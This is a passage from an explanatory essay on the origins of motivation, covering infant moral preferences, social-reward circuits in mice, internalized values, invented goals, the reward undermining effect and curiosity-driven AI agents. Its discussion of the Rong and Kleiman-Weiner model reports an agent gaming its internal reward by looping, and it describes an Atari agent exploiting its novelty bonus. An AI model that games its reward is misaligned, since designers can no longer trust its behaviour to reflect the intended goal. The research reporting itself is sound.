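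More seriously, other laboratories could not always reproduce the preference. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, twice repeated a version in which one puppet helps another to open a box, and did not find the effect either time. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated the hill experiment with detailed advice from Hamlin, and exactly half of their infants chose the helper.

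ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that jointly repeat well-known infant experiments, then repeated the hill experiment, and Hamlin helped to lead the work. In *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, Lucca, Yuen and colleagues tested 1,018 infants in 37 laboratories and analysed the results of 567 of them, aged five and a half to ten and a half months. Of the infants who watched characters help and hinder a climber, 49% chose the helper. Of those who watched the characters push a lifeless object in the same ways, 56% chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from 50%. With about 300 infants in the first group, chance could shift the result by roughly 6 percentage points either way, so even a true preference of 60% is very unlikely for these videos.

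Michael Frank, a Stanford psychologist who took part in the project, argued in *Some thoughts on ManyBabies 4* (2024) that the original finding may have been a false positive, but that the videos may also have been at fault, perhaps because they were too fast. The project tested a huge number of babies but used only one set of videos. Frank admits that the second explanation is not very cheering either, because it would mean that a large group of experts designed the best version of the experiment they could and did not know how to produce the effect.

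Hamlin has continued to find a preference in new experiments that use different methods. Geraci, Hamlin and their colleagues tested five-day-olds in a hospital in Sicily. The newborns saw two looping cartoons side by side. In one, a grey ball pushed a struggling ball up a slope, and in the other it pushed the struggling ball down. The newborns looked at the helping for about 46 seconds and at the hindering for 30. When the ball being pushed never moved by itself, they had no reliable preference over the whole test. A second group of newborns also looked longer at helping (45 seconds against 28), but the team could not repeat the version in which the pushed ball never moved by itself, because the lead researcher was moving to another university.

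*Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (Woo, Tsang and Hamlin, 2026) tested infants at home over Zoom. The infants watched one rabbit puppet return a bear's lost ball and another run off with it. Both rabbits then appeared on the screen while a recorded voice asked "Who do you like?" The infants looked at the helper for 10.1 seconds and at the other rabbit for 6.6 seconds. When one of the rabbits acted out of character only on the last of its five turns, the evidence for a preference was mixed. When it did so only on its first turn, the preference disappeared.

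| Experiment | Age | What the infants did | Favoured the helper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hamlin and colleagues, 2007 | 6 and 10 months | Reached | 26 of 28 |
| Schlingloff and colleagues | 14 to 16 months | Reached | 16 of 32 |
| Lucca and colleagues | 5.5 to 10.5 months | Chose by hand | 49% of about 300 |
| Geraci and colleagues, two groups | 5 days | Looked | 14 of 18, twice |
| Woo and colleagues | 11 months | Looked | 22 of 24 |

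Woo and colleagues point out that pooled estimates still favour a preference when they include the failures. But those estimates also include any small published studies that found an effect by chance, so I put more weight on 300 infants tested to a plan fixed in advance. The recent successes measured looking, which is a weaker sign of liking than reaching because infants also look at what they can learn from. Geraci and colleagues accept that newborns may only have noticed that one ball's movements matched the other's. It's Innate's podcast interview *Moral kombat (with Kiley Hamlin)* (2026) covers Hamlin's recent trouble reproducing classic findings in the laboratory but not online, which is hard to explain if the preference is strong.

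Even a solid preference for helpers would not be evidence of concern, since a baby may prefer helpers only because they are useful to have nearby. To show concern, a child has to care how someone else fares.

### Helping and being watched

Geraci and colleagues cite work in which babies as young as three months showed concern for someone in distress, and this concern predicted how helpful they were later. Helping itself develops after this early concern. *When revealed after the fact, selfish intentions undermine prosocial actions in 5-year-olds* summarises studies in which toddlers comfort others and help them reach their goals, with less prompting as the second year goes on. By three, children protest when someone treats another person badly.

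A toddler who picks up a dropped peg might want to see the peg back in its place, to be thanked, or to start a game. Robert Hepach, Amrisha Vaish and Michael Tomasello (2012) separated some of these motives by measuring two-year-olds' pupils, which widen with arousal, while an adult needed help. The children's pupils shrank about as much when another adult helped as when the children helped, and stayed wide when nobody did. The children seem to have wanted the adult to get help, whoever gave it, which suggests concern for the adult rather than a wish for credit. They may also simply dislike seeing a task left unfinished.

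Felix Warneken and Tomasello had earlier given some 20-month-olds a toy each time they helped. When the toys stopped, these children helped less than children who had never received any. The rewarded children were like the child who loses interest in reading after getting stickers for it, which suggests that they had been intrinsically motivated to help.

The wish for approval is harder to detect because a baby who likes smiles behaves much like one who wants to be thought well of. But approval depends on what someone else thinks of you. Sara Valencia Botto and Philippe Rochat (2018) gave toddlers a toy with two remote controls. The experimenter had said "Wow!" after using one and "Uh oh!" after using the other. By age two, children were more likely to use the approved remote when she was watching. In experiments by Jan Engelmann and colleagues, children by age five shared more and stole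 less when another child was watching.

A child who wants approval may behave well only while someone is watching. Conscience, which guides behavior even when nobody is watching, develops over years, partly through what children learn from the people who raise them.

### Why mice like company

Brain research on social reward has mostly studied company, because a mouse's desire for company is easier to test than any desire for a good reputation. One common method adapts a test for addictive drugs. As *Striatal Circuits as a Common Node for Autism Pathophysiology* explains, experimenters house mice with others in one setting and alone in another, then let them choose between the settings. If the mice prefer the setting they associate with company, the test does not show whether company was rewarding or isolation was unpleasant.

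In 2013 Gül Dölen and her colleagues at Stanford used this test to study oxytocin, a hormone that also acts as a signal between neurons. In their experiments, described in *Autism Spectrum Disorders and Drug Addiction*, a drug that blocked oxytocin receptors in the nucleus accumbens abolished the preference for the social setting. Removing the receptors from the accumbens' own cells did not. The preference depended instead on receptors on the fibres that bring serotonin to the accumbens from the dorsal raphe nucleus, in the brainstem. Blocking one type of serotonin receptor in the accumbens also abolished the preference, so company became rewarding only when oxytocin and serotonin acted together.

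Oxytocin also acts on the dopamine neurons of the ventral tegmental area. Lin Hung and colleagues (2017) found that mice spent more time with other mice when the experimenters stimulated oxytocin fibres there, and less when the experimenters silenced the fibres. According to *Missing pieces in decoding the brain oxytocin puzzle*, these oxytocin neurons excite the dopamine neurons that project to the accumbens.

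Clément Solié and colleagues (2022) trained mice to press a lever that opened a door to another mouse. The activity of the mice's dopamine neurons fitted a prediction error in which the reward was meeting the other mouse instead of juice. Company is therefore part of r in the formula for δ, or at least acts as if it were. But the mouse behind the door was a stranger, so some of the reward may have come from novelty.

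None of these chemicals is a dedicated social signal. Dopamine and serotonin have many other functions, and even oxytocin may be less essential than the drug experiments suggest. *Oxytocin and vasopressin* reports that prairie voles, which form lasting pairs, stopped preferring their partners when researchers blocked either oxytocin receptors or one kind of dopamine receptor. But in 2023 Kristen Berendzen and her colleagues bred voles with no oxytocin receptors, and these voles paired up normally. Evidently, bonds can form in another way when the brain develops without oxytocin signalling.

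### A need that builds up

Social contact differs from novelty and competence in that going without it creates something like a deficit. Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, separated adult female mice from their sisters and then reunited them. The longer the mice had been apart, the more time they spent together afterwards, though isolation beyond five days made no further difference. An hour together was enough to satisfy the need that had built up over five days.

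The simplest reward function that would produce this is:

reward = need before − need after

Suppose the need rises by 2 units for each day alone, up to a maximum of 10, and an hour of company brings it back to zero. That hour is then worth 10 units after five days alone, 2 after one day, and nothing to a mouse that has just had plenty of company. The formula also counts time alone as a loss, because the need is rising. Without this loss, an agent could earn reward indefinitely by repeatedly leaving company and returning.

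This is Hull's drive reduction with company added as a need, and the brain appears to work in a similar way. Liu and colleagues found neurons in the hypothalamus that became active when a mouse was alone and stopped firing when it was reunited with other mice. Activating these neurons with light made mice seek company even when they had just had plenty of it. Mice also avoided places where the light came on, so the active state seems to be unpleasant. A second group of neurons became active at reunions and sent mostly inhibitory signals directly to the first group. Activating the second group made isolated mice less eager for company, and the mice liked the places where this happened.

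Dopamine rose in the nucleus accumbens when the mice were reunited, and a drug that prolonged its effect made them interact more. Drawing on animal research, *The effect of intranasal oxytocin on social reward processing in humans* (Kraus, Výborová and Silani, 2023) distinguishes "wanting" a reward, which depends on dopamine, from "liking" it once it comes. The mouse results fit this distinction, since the extra dopamine may have made the mice want company more without making them enjoy it more.

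The mouse hypothalamus seems to rely heavily on touch to detect whether other mice are present. Mice that could hear and smell their sisters through a perforated divider were as eager for contact after three days as mice that had been completely alone. Liu and colleagues then gave isolated mice a tunnel lined with soft cloth, an idea borrowed from Harlow, whose infant monkeys clung to a cloth "mother" even when a wire one supplied the milk. After 30 trips through the tunnel, the mice were less eager for company, and a bare tunnel had no such effect. In recordings, stroking by the cloth reduced activity in more than 90% of the neurons that signal isolation.

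A mouse can meet part of its need for company with a piece of cloth. This hardly matters in a nest, where anything soft and warm is usually another mouse. But if an engineer copied the circuit into a machine, the machine could also meet part of its need for company with no one there.

The result also has limits, even among mice. One of the two strains that Liu and colleagues studied closely showed no preference for the cloth. *Short-term social isolation acts on hypothalamic neurons to promote social behavior* describes neurons in the same part of the hypothalamus that became active when isolated females met another female. Temporarily silencing them made the mice investigate each other less, but destroying them did not.

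In people, Livia Tomova and her colleagues (2020) found some of the same pattern. Forty adults spent ten hours alone, without phones or social media, and on another day went ten hours without food. After each session, they lay in a scanner and looked at pictures of food, people socializing, and flowers. The midbrain region containing dopamine neurons responded more to food after the fast and more to the social pictures after the isolation, and the response was larger in people who reported stronger cravings. Activity in the striatum and cortex differed between the two cravings. Hunger and loneliness may share a signal that something is missing, while other regions represent whether it is food or company.

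### What nobody has measured in babies

The animal circuits have been studied mostly in adult or adolescent rodents, and they mainly reward contact. People who want to give machines human social motives usually have in mind concern for others and conscience. A mouse that runs to its sister after five days apart does not necessarily care what happened to her in that time.

A few experiments come closer to showing concern for others. James Burkett and colleagues (2016) found that prairie voles groomed a familiar companion more after it had received electric shocks out of their sight, and that blocking oxytocin receptors in the anterior cingulate cortex stopped this. The grooming may be a simple form of comforting, though it might also calm the vole that does it. In imaging studies of human adults, the striatum was active when money went to a charity (Harbaugh, Mayr and Burghart, 2007) and when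 people learned that strangers thought well of them (Izuma, Saito and Sadato, 2008). But adults have had decades to learn what charity and reputation are worth, so these responses could reflect learned value instead of innate reward.

There is very little direct evidence from the reward circuits of infants, although they would be the right people to study. In *Neural selectivity for social interactions in the infant brain*, Mello, Serraille and colleagues (2026) shone near-infrared light through the scalps of babies aged six and ten months to measure brain activity. Areas towards the back and side of the cortex responded more when the babies saw two people face and approach each other than when the two faced away from each other and moved apart. This shows that the babies' brains distinguish social interaction, but the light reaches only the outer cortex, so the study could not measure activity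 in the striatum or the dopamine neurons, which lie much deeper.

The closest evidence of a reward response comes from Yasuyo Minagawa-Kawai and colleagues (2009), who used the same kind of light on babies about a year old. When the babies watched their own mother smile, activity rose over the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that helps represent the value of rewards in adults. But a year-old baby has seen that smile at thousands of feeds, so we can't tell from this response whether the smile was rewarding from the start. No published study appears to have recorded a human newborn's dopamine system responding to a face, a voice or a touch.

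## From innate drives to self-chosen goals

Adults pursue goals that nobody is born with, such as running a marathon or collecting beetles. Marathon training is uncomfortable and entering a race costs money, while sorting beetles brings no food and little company. Novelty, competence and social reward explain part of the appeal, since there are always more beetles to find, a runner can get faster, and both hobbies have clubs. But collecting moths or swimming would satisfy the same drives just as well. A theory of adult goals has to explain how a few innate rewards lead to one particular pursuit, and why people keep at it when it is going badly and nobody is watching.

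Researchers have proposed that people come to want things for their own sake that once only led to a reward, internalize the approval of those who raised them, invent goals much as they invent games, and choose whatever seems likely to go better than they expect. These proposals are compatible, since one person could easily do all four.

### When a means becomes an end

Money is useless in itself, yet some people keep accumulating it long after they have enough to spend. Rigoli (2026) argues in *On the origin of the reward function* that experience can turn a means such as money into an end valued for itself. If so, people learn part of their reward function instead of inheriting all of it.

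His main evidence comes from a stricter test of what Hull called secondary reinforcement. Rats that have learned that a visual cue comes before food will press a lever just to see the cue, but they might do so only because they expect food to follow. To check this, Parkinson and colleagues (2005) taught rats that a cue predicted sugar water, then paired the sugar water with a chemical that made them ill. The rats still pressed the lever for the cue. When the chain of learned associations is longer, responding seems to depend even less on food. In a 1980 study by Robert Rescorla, animals learned that a cue came before food, and then that a tone came before the cue. When the food lost its value, they stopped responding to the cue but kept responding to the tone.

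An ordinary value function could produce Parkinson's result too. If the cue has a stored value of 10, making the rat ill from sugar water does not change that number, because the rat has never seen the cue lead to illness. Rigoli anticipates this objection and replies that the stored value enters the reward function when the animal plans what to do. This is partly a dispute about words, but in practice the cue behaves more like an out-of-date estimate than a new reward, because its effect fades without food, as with Hull's other secondary reinforcers.

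That makes it hard to explain how an interest in beetles can last forty years. Rigoli points out that a faded response to a cue can return in a new place, and that people tend to keep the ethical values they form by the end of adolescence. But nobody has tested whether a cue that animals once worked for becomes rewarding again in the same way, and people may keep their values because friends and family reward those values throughout their lives. It is also unclear how conditioning could make something as abstract as respect for tradition rewarding. In an explanation he calls speculative, Rigoli suggests that someone who has won approval for attending services, wearing traditional clothes and obeying their parents might work out what these have in common and start to want that.

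People may also pick up ends by watching others. Greer and Singer-Dudek (2008) gave children aged three to five a plastic disc for each correct answer, but this didn't improve their performance. After the children saw other children receive discs, they did better when correct answers earned a disc. Rigoli considers this and similar studies the best evidence that people adopt ends from others, because the discs never led to anything else. But an adult who hands a disc to another child seems to be showing approval. If the disc became a sign of that approval, as it may have, the children were still seeking an innate social reward. There are few clean studies of this kind.

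Rigoli suggests that curiosity might count as acquired, since a new toy loses its value as the child gets used to it. This does not follow, because a particular toy can lose its value while the rule that new things are rewarding stays innate, just as a meal loses its appeal to someone who has eaten.

### Taking over a parent's approval

Ryan and Deci's self-determination theory starts from three innate psychological needs: competence, autonomy (the need to act by one's own choice) and relatedness (the need to belong with other people). According to the theory, people internalize other people's goals, or make them their own, more fully when the goals are presented in a way that meets these needs.

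A man might start running because his doctor nags him. Later he runs because he would be ashamed to skip a day, then because he believes his health matters, and finally because being fit is part of who he is. Ryan and Deci still class this last motive as extrinsic, because he runs for something other than the running, but he no longer needs the doctor. Their theory predicts that he will get further along this path if the doctor explains the reasons and leaves him some choice. It doesn't specify what changes in his head as his motives change.

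*Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) models one possible mechanism on a computer. An artificial learner moves around a grid of 25 squares with three obstacles and one green square. Each step forward subtracts 0.045 points, and a simulated caregiver gives 0.4 points when the learner reaches the green square, so a four-step trip earns 0.22 points. After 6,000 rounds the caregiver leaves. The same trip then loses 0.18 points, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent soon stops going to the green square.

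The alternative agent has a second network that learns to predict the caregiver's reward for each action in each situation. Its total reward is:

reward = cost of moving + caregiver's reward if she is present, or predicted reward if she is absent

This agent kept reaching the green square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner also trained agents on grids with one obstacle and then moved them to grids with five. The predicted reward let these agents keep learning without a caregiver, and they ended up doing about as well as agents that still received the caregiver's real rewards. In another version, the caregiver rewarded the learner when a second character reached the green square, which that character could do only if the learner moved a boulder out of its way. The agent with the internal reward kept helping after the caregiver left.

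Internalization can also go wrong in this model. When the second network had only a twelfth of the usual training data, the agent earned more and more internal reward after the caregiver left, but it reached the green square less often. It had found loops that the network wrongly predicted were good. This is specification gaming, which means earning high reward in a way that nobody intended, except that here the reward comes from the agent's conscience instead of a designer's reward function. A child who has learned that a tidy room has nothing on the floor may do something similar by pushing everything under the bed.

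The model avoids the fading seen in conditioned reinforcement only because the second network stops learning when the caregiver leaves. Children keep learning from friends, teachers and disappointments, and the simulation doesn't show whether they store approval in this way. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner also point out that their agent takes approval literally. If the caregiver praised it for moving the boulder, as most parents would, it would learn to treat moving boulders as the goal.

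The agent resembles the man who would be ashamed to skip a run. It acts as if someone were still judging it, which is a fairly shallow form of internalization in self-determination theory. The model also cannot explain why a girl would become interested in beetles in a family that hates insects, since nobody ever approved of that interest.

### Goals as small programs

People often set themselves goals that nobody taught them and that serve no obvious purpose. One Englishman, Gareth Wild, decided to park in every space in his supermarket's car park. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) propose in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* that such a goal is a small mental program that scores what happens. Wild's program might award one point each time he parked in a space for the first time and end when he had used them all. On this view, people can create new reward functions for themselves whenever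 they like.

To study this, Davidson's team put adults in a simulated child's bedroom full of balls, blocks and furniture and asked them to invent a single-player game with a scoring system. The researchers translated 98 of the games into a programming language by hand. For example, a game of throwing balls into a bin became a check that the player held a ball, and that the ball then flew through the air and ended up in the bin.

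The five most common parts made up almost half of all those used in the programs, while 63 of the 126 distinct parts appeared only once. People evidently build new goals mainly by recombining familiar parts, with an occasional original one. They also drew on common sense about objects, proposing to throw balls and stack blocks but never to stack balls.

Davidson and colleagues then built a model that generated games. It learned to score programs by comparing the human games with scrambled versions of them, and it altered and recombined programs to find high-scoring ones. A hundred people rated the results on five-point scales without knowing which games people had invented. When the model's games were of a type that participants had also invented, raters found them about as human-like and as much fun as the participants' own. This comparison is imprecise, because raters often disagreed and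 the data are consistent with a difference in human-likeness of up to about 0.7 points. Games of entirely new types scored 1.4 points lower than human games for human-likeness and 1.0 lower for fun.

The instructions asked for a score, so the experiment was also bound to produce goals that could be written as programs. The team left out eight games that were too unclear or too complicated to translate. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that it is not obvious how to write a program for "I want to do well in school", and the same must be true of many goals that shape people's lives. The bigger gap is that the model explains what a goal might consist of but not why someone adopts it. Almost nobody would pursue Wild's goal, for example, although anyone could invent it in a minute.

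Children readily adopt odd goals when they play. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) describes two experiments in which Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz (2023) offered four- and five-year-olds an easy way and a hard way to do something. When an adult asked the children to fetch a pencil from a wall, most took one within easy reach. When the adult suggested playing a game to get the pencil, the children tended to choose one they had to jump for. In the other experiment, a box of stickers stood at the end of a spiral marked on the floor. Children who had to fetch the stickers all walked straight to the box, but most of those invited to play followed the spiral.

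The children had taken on a new goal, such as following the line, and pursued it sensibly. They may have done so partly because the phrase "play a game" suggested that the adult wanted something more interesting than fetching a pencil. But nobody told them what the game was, and they willingly made an extra effort that they could have avoided.

### Better than expected

People can invent many goals, so they need a way to choose among them. Gershman proposes that they choose the goal with the largest expected prediction error, meaning the one that will turn out better than they currently expect. He calls this kind of rule a subjective function because it depends on the agent's own beliefs. Two people in the same situation can therefore rationally choose different goals.

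Suppose a runner has never covered 10 kilometres. Reaching the goal counts as a reward of 1, and to keep things simple later rewards count as much as earlier ones. At the start she gives herself a 30% chance, so her estimate is 0.3. Halfway, feeling good, she raises it to 0.6, which is a prediction error of +0.3. At the finish she receives 1 instead of 0.6, an error of +0.4. The errors add up to 0.7, which is the reward minus her first estimate, because the estimate in the middle cancels out. If she fails, they add up to −0.3. Averaged over success and failure, the total is always:

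expected prediction error = actual value − estimated value

| Goal | Actual chance | Chance she expects | Expected prediction error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run her usual 5 km | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Run 10 km for the first time | 0.7 | 0.3 | +0.4 |
| Win an Olympic marathon | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Beat her sister, whom she underrates | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.3 |

She should therefore try the 10 kilometres. Once she knows she can do it, the attraction disappears and she needs a new goal, perhaps a half marathon. The rule resembles learning progress, except that only improvements in expected reward count. It is also hard to cheat, because someone who decided to find everything wonderful would soon expect it to be, and the difference would be zero.

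Gershman connects the idea to several findings about happiness. People quickly get used to good things, and lottery winners are not generally happier than others. In one gambling experiment, people's moment-to-moment happiness depended strongly on their recent prediction errors. Many people also prefer payments that rise over time, even when the total is smaller. The rule would explain why people who overrate their prospects avoid learning the truth, as some people at risk of Huntington's disease avoid genetic tests. But these findings have other explanations, and they don't show how people choose goals.

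The theory has a deeper difficulty. If the runner could tell that 10 kilometres would go better than she expected, she should already expect it to go better. Gershman handles this by holding the runner's estimate fixed while she chooses, but then she needs some other way to guess the actual value, which she does not know. She might notice that runners no fitter than she is manage the distance, but a sensible estimate would already include that. Gershman says the framework is not yet a fully worked-out algorithm.

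The basic rule also can't explain why someone would run the same 5 kilometres every Sunday for thirty years. Gershman's more general version, which mixes expected prediction error with ordinary value, can. But the mixture can differ from person to person, so this version will be hard to test unless researchers can measure the mixture separately from the goals people choose.

Bardach and Murayama's *The role of rewards in motivation* explains long-lasting interests differently. Someone who learns about beetles notices gaps in her knowledge that she could not have seen before, finds more significance in each new fact, and becomes better at learning the next one. Each of these changes makes further learning more rewarding. The process could begin with almost anything, including a prize for a school project, which would explain why one person becomes interested in beetles and another in moths.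 This account does not explain why most school projects don't lead to a lasting interest.

### Do rewards add up?

The simplest assumption is that enjoyment of an activity and any external reward for it add up. Suppose drawing gives a child 4 units of reward and a prize for drawing gives another 6. While the prizes last, she learns to value drawing at 10. When they stop, the prediction error is negative. If she corrects half the error each time she draws, the value falls to 7, then 5.5, then 4.75, but never below 4. On this assumption, past prizes should leave her at least as keen on drawing as she was at the start.

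Edward Deci tested this kind of prediction in 1971 with 24 students and a puzzle made of plastic pieces. The students came for three sessions, and in the second he paid half of them a dollar for each shape they completed. In every session he left the room for eight minutes while someone secretly timed how long they kept working on the puzzle when they could have read a magazine. From the first session to the third, the time fell by about 50 seconds among the paid students and rose by about 28 seconds among the others. With so few students, the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard. In a later experiment, praise did not have this effect. *Beyond Reinforcement* (2019) describes how this work broke with behaviourism and led to self-determination theory.

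Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett published a stronger test in 1973. They chose 51 nursery-school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. Some agreed to draw to win a "Good Player" certificate with a gold star and a ribbon. Others received the same certificate as a surprise after drawing, and the rest received nothing. One to two weeks later, the pens were available in the classroom during free play.

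| Group | Share of free time spent drawing |
| --- | --- |
| Expected the certificate | 8.6% |
| Received it as a surprise | 18.1% |
| Received nothing | 16.7% |

Children who had drawn for a prize drew half as much as children who had never had one, which simple addition cannot explain. The surprise group shows that receiving the certificate did no harm, so the harm must have come from drawing in order to get it. Lepper and his colleagues thought that the children had concluded from their own behaviour that they drew for prizes. According to self-determination theory, the prize made them feel controlled, which frustrated their need for autonomy. Psychologists call the result the undermining effect. Warneken and Tomasello's toddlers, who helped less after receiving toys for helping, seem to show it as well.

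### How common is undermining?

In 1994, Judy Cameron and David Pierce combined the results of 96 studies and concluded that rewards do not generally reduce intrinsic motivation. They found a negative effect only when people expected a tangible reward just for taking part. Deci, Richard Koestner and Ryan objected that the analysis had mixed interesting tasks with dull ones, for which people have no intrinsic motivation to undermine. In 1999, they analyzed 128 studies and found that tangible rewards reduced how much people later chose to do an interesting activity by 0.28 to 0.40 standard deviations, whether the reward was for taking part, finishing or doing well. Praise increased how much they chose to do it by 0.33 standard deviations.

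Cameron and her colleagues replied in 2001 with another analysis, which separated interesting tasks from dull ones. Rewards for dull tasks increased later motivation. Rewards for interesting tasks also undermined motivation, but mainly when they were tangible, expected and only loosely tied to performance. Bardach and Murayama report that, in this analysis, rewards for how well people performed either increased intrinsic motivation or made no difference. The two sides therefore agreed about the nursery-school result, and their dispute was mostly about rewards for good work.

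The effect is real but moderate, and it does not appear in everyone. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, a 2026 review, notes that the 1999 analysis found more undermining in children than in college students. It also cites an analysis of 65 data sets from people with intellectual and developmental disabilities, in which the average effect was indistinguishable from zero.

Brain imaging has not settled how payment undermines intrinsic motivation. In *Neural basis of the undermining effect of monetary reward on intrinsic motivation* (Murayama, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2010), people played an enjoyable game of trying to stop a stopwatch at exactly five seconds. Those who had earned money for it later played less in their free time, and activity in the front of their striatum and in their prefrontal cortex also fell. This suggests that the money had made them value the game less.

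Albrecht, Abeler and colleagues (2014) later compared payment with praise in *The brain correlates of the effects of monetary and verbal rewards*. According to Ayabe, in *Beyond the Undermining Effect*, they did not find the fall in brain activity after payment, and activity stayed level or rose after praise. Ayabe ran the stopwatch game with 54 people, who received money, praise or nothing in the first half. No one received anything in the second half. Activity in reward regions fell in the unrewarded group but not in the other two, the reverse of the 2010 result. The paid group played less in the second free period than in the first, but the drop was not reliably bigger than in the unrewarded group.

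Ayabe concludes that payment can preserve how much people like a game while reducing how much they want to play it. But participants' own ratings of enjoyment held up in the unrewarded group and declined in the other two, as undermining would predict. Ayabe attributes this to the weaknesses of questionnaires completed after the experiment. That is possible, but activity in the striatum is not a direct measure of enjoyment either. With 18 people per group, none of this is strong evidence, and the case for undermining still rests on behavioural evidence.

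### What this means for a designer

The designer of a curious agent usually adds the two kinds of reward:

total = intrinsic reward + weight × extrinsic reward

An agent with this formula has no mechanism for undermining. If its designer removes the extrinsic term, the intrinsic term is unchanged, and the agent can relearn the value of exploring. While both terms are active, the agent may hardly explore because pursuing a large extrinsic reward takes up most of its time. This resembles undermining, but it should end when the extrinsic reward does.

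To copy the human result, a designer would need the extrinsic reward to change the intrinsic one. For example:

total = (1 − c) × intrinsic reward + extrinsic reward

Here c is how far the agent regards the activity as something it does for the prize. With c at one half, the child who got 4 units from drawing gets 2, and she still gets 2 after the prizes stop if c stays the same. That would fit a child who draws half as much as before, although nobody has shown that time spent drawing is proportional to reward. Calculating c is hard because the same certificate must leave c near zero when it comes as a surprise and raise c when the child has agreed to draw for it. The agent would therefore need to represent why it is doing the activity.

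Few designers would want external rewards to weaken an agent's curiosity. But an agent that simply adds its rewards together is a poor model of human motivation in this well-studied respect, and its designer cannot assume that it will respond to incentives as people do. Adding rewards also cannot account for goals that people adopt from others or invent for themselves, because the designer has to specify in advance everything the agent finds rewarding.

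### A cause or a description?

This leaves open whether intrinsic motivation causes behaviour or is only a name for it. Murayama and Jach (2025), in *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher-order behavior*, argue that psychologists treat needs and motives as the causes of a wide range of behaviour without saying what these are or how they produce it. They call this the black-box problem. In their view, motivation is a pattern that people notice in their own behaviour and experience, and the causes are the underlying mental computations. For example, someone with the growing interest that Bardach and Murayama describe seems to be driven by a strong motive, but the model contains only rewards, knowledge and questions. This criticism goes further than the old complaint about circularity, because even a theory that makes testable predictions, as Berlyne's does, may leave the process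 behind the behaviour unexplained.

The journal published 25 commentaries. Scarantino (2025), in *Motivational constructs*, replied that motives are real and cause behaviour. Something made of smaller processes can still be a cause. Temperature, for example, is only the average motion of molecules, yet warmth melts ice. *Resurrecting the “black-box” conundrum* (2025) accepts some of the criticism but doubts that a computational model has revealed the processes behind motivation. Other commentators said that many theories of motivation already describe specific processes, and that computations alone do not explain why people differ or why the same person behaves differently at school and at home.

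Scarantino's reply is enough to defend the everyday use of the word. Knowing that a pupil is intrinsically motivated helps a teacher predict what the pupil will do when the rewards stop, even if the teacher doesn't know the mechanism. The criticism matters much more to someone building a machine, who has to write down a rule and has several to choose from for competence alone.

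## Artificial agents trained on curiosity and competence rewards

Engineers have turned most of these motives into reward functions, and the resulting machines often learn better than machines that explore at random. Some also behave a little like young children, fiddling with objects, passing through stages and making mistakes that toddlers make. Only data from children can show whether the same rewards drive them, because a reward can speed up a machine's learning without making the machine childlike, and a machine and a child can behave alike for different reasons.

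### A robot dog and a video game

In the mid-2000s, Oudeyer's team put a Sony robot dog on a baby's play mat and rewarded it only for learning progress. The robot could turn its head, bite, swat and make sounds. It had a toy to bite, a hanging toy to swat, and a second robot nearby that imitated its calls. At first it tried everything in no particular order. Then it concentrated on one kind of action at a time, learned which toy each action worked on, and later spent much of its time calling to the other robot. proto.life's *curious robots will teach us about ourselves* (2017) describes one of these robots trying a limb several times before it turned its head and made a cry like a jungle bird's.

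Nobody had programmed the order of these stages. Oudeyer and Smith (2016), in *How Evolution May Work Through Curiosity-Driven Developmental Process*, review models of this kind and argue that curiosity can organise development without a preset plan. The robot shows that this is possible, but it is weak evidence about babies, because the engineers had chosen a handful of ready-made actions and toys, some easier to learn about than others, and that choice did much to determine the order.

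The best-known success came from an agent that nobody designed to resemble a child. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to climb ladders, cross a rope and jump over a rolling skull before scoring any points at all. An agent that presses buttons at random almost never gets that far, so it has nothing to learn from. In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues at OpenAI and the University of Edinburgh solved this with a bonus called random network distillation, which uses two neural networks:

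- The first has random connections that never change. It turns each screen into a list of numbers, which have no meaning but are always the same for the same screen.
- The second learns to reproduce those numbers from the screens the agent has seen.

The bonus is the second network's error, which is small for familiar screens and large for screens unlike any the agent has seen, so it measures novelty without counting visits. It also avoids one version of the noisy-TV problem, because the agent never has to predict what will happen next. A television that kept showing new pictures could still hold the agent's attention.

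Trained on both this bonus and the game's own points, the agent scored about 8,200 on average, compared with about 2,500 for the same learning method without the bonus and about 4,700 for human players. It occasionally finished the first level. Once it had collected all the points it could reliably get, it began jumping back and forth over the skull and darting between laser gates. Close encounters with deadly objects usually end the game, so the agent had seen few screens that showed it surviving one, and those screens still earned a bonus.

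### Adults, children and agents in one game

Few studies have put people and curiosity-driven agents in the same world. In the closest comparison so far, *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026), 24 adults, 26 children aged 8 to 12 and several kinds of artificial agent played Crafter, a simple game modelled on Minecraft. Players wander over a grid, find food and water, fight monsters and make tools. Some steps depend on others. For example, a player needs wood to make a pickaxe and a pickaxe to mine coal. A player who dies starts again in a new world with nothing.

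The children and adults watched a short video about the controller and could then play for up to 20 minutes. They had no goal and saw no score. On average, children made more than 1,300 moves and adults more than 2,700.

Three kinds of agent, with 13 of each, trained for a million steps. NovelD agents earned a reward for crossing from familiar situations into new ones, and used random network distillation to tell familiar from new. APT agents earned a reward for visiting as wide a spread of situations as possible. The third kind, a control, earned a point the first time it reached each milestone in a game, such as making a pickaxe. A fourth kind pressed buttons at random.

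Both curious agents generally explored better than the random one, and NovelD beat APT on every score but one. NovelD did about as well as the children, except that the children covered more of the map. Adults beat both curious agents on every score. The control agents, which were rewarded for exactly the right things, reached about as many milestones per game as adults on average. So the learning method was capable of playing Crafter well, and the curiosity rewards caused at least part of the gap between the curious agents and adults.

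The comparison was not quite even. The agents received labels for what was on the screen, so they did not have to recognise a tree from its pixels, but the labels did not include the fact that trees provide wood and that people make tools from it. Most of the children and about half the adults had also played Minecraft, although the team found this made little difference. The agents' scores came from 25 games spread evenly over their training, including early games when they had learned hardly anything.

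### Which reward were people following?

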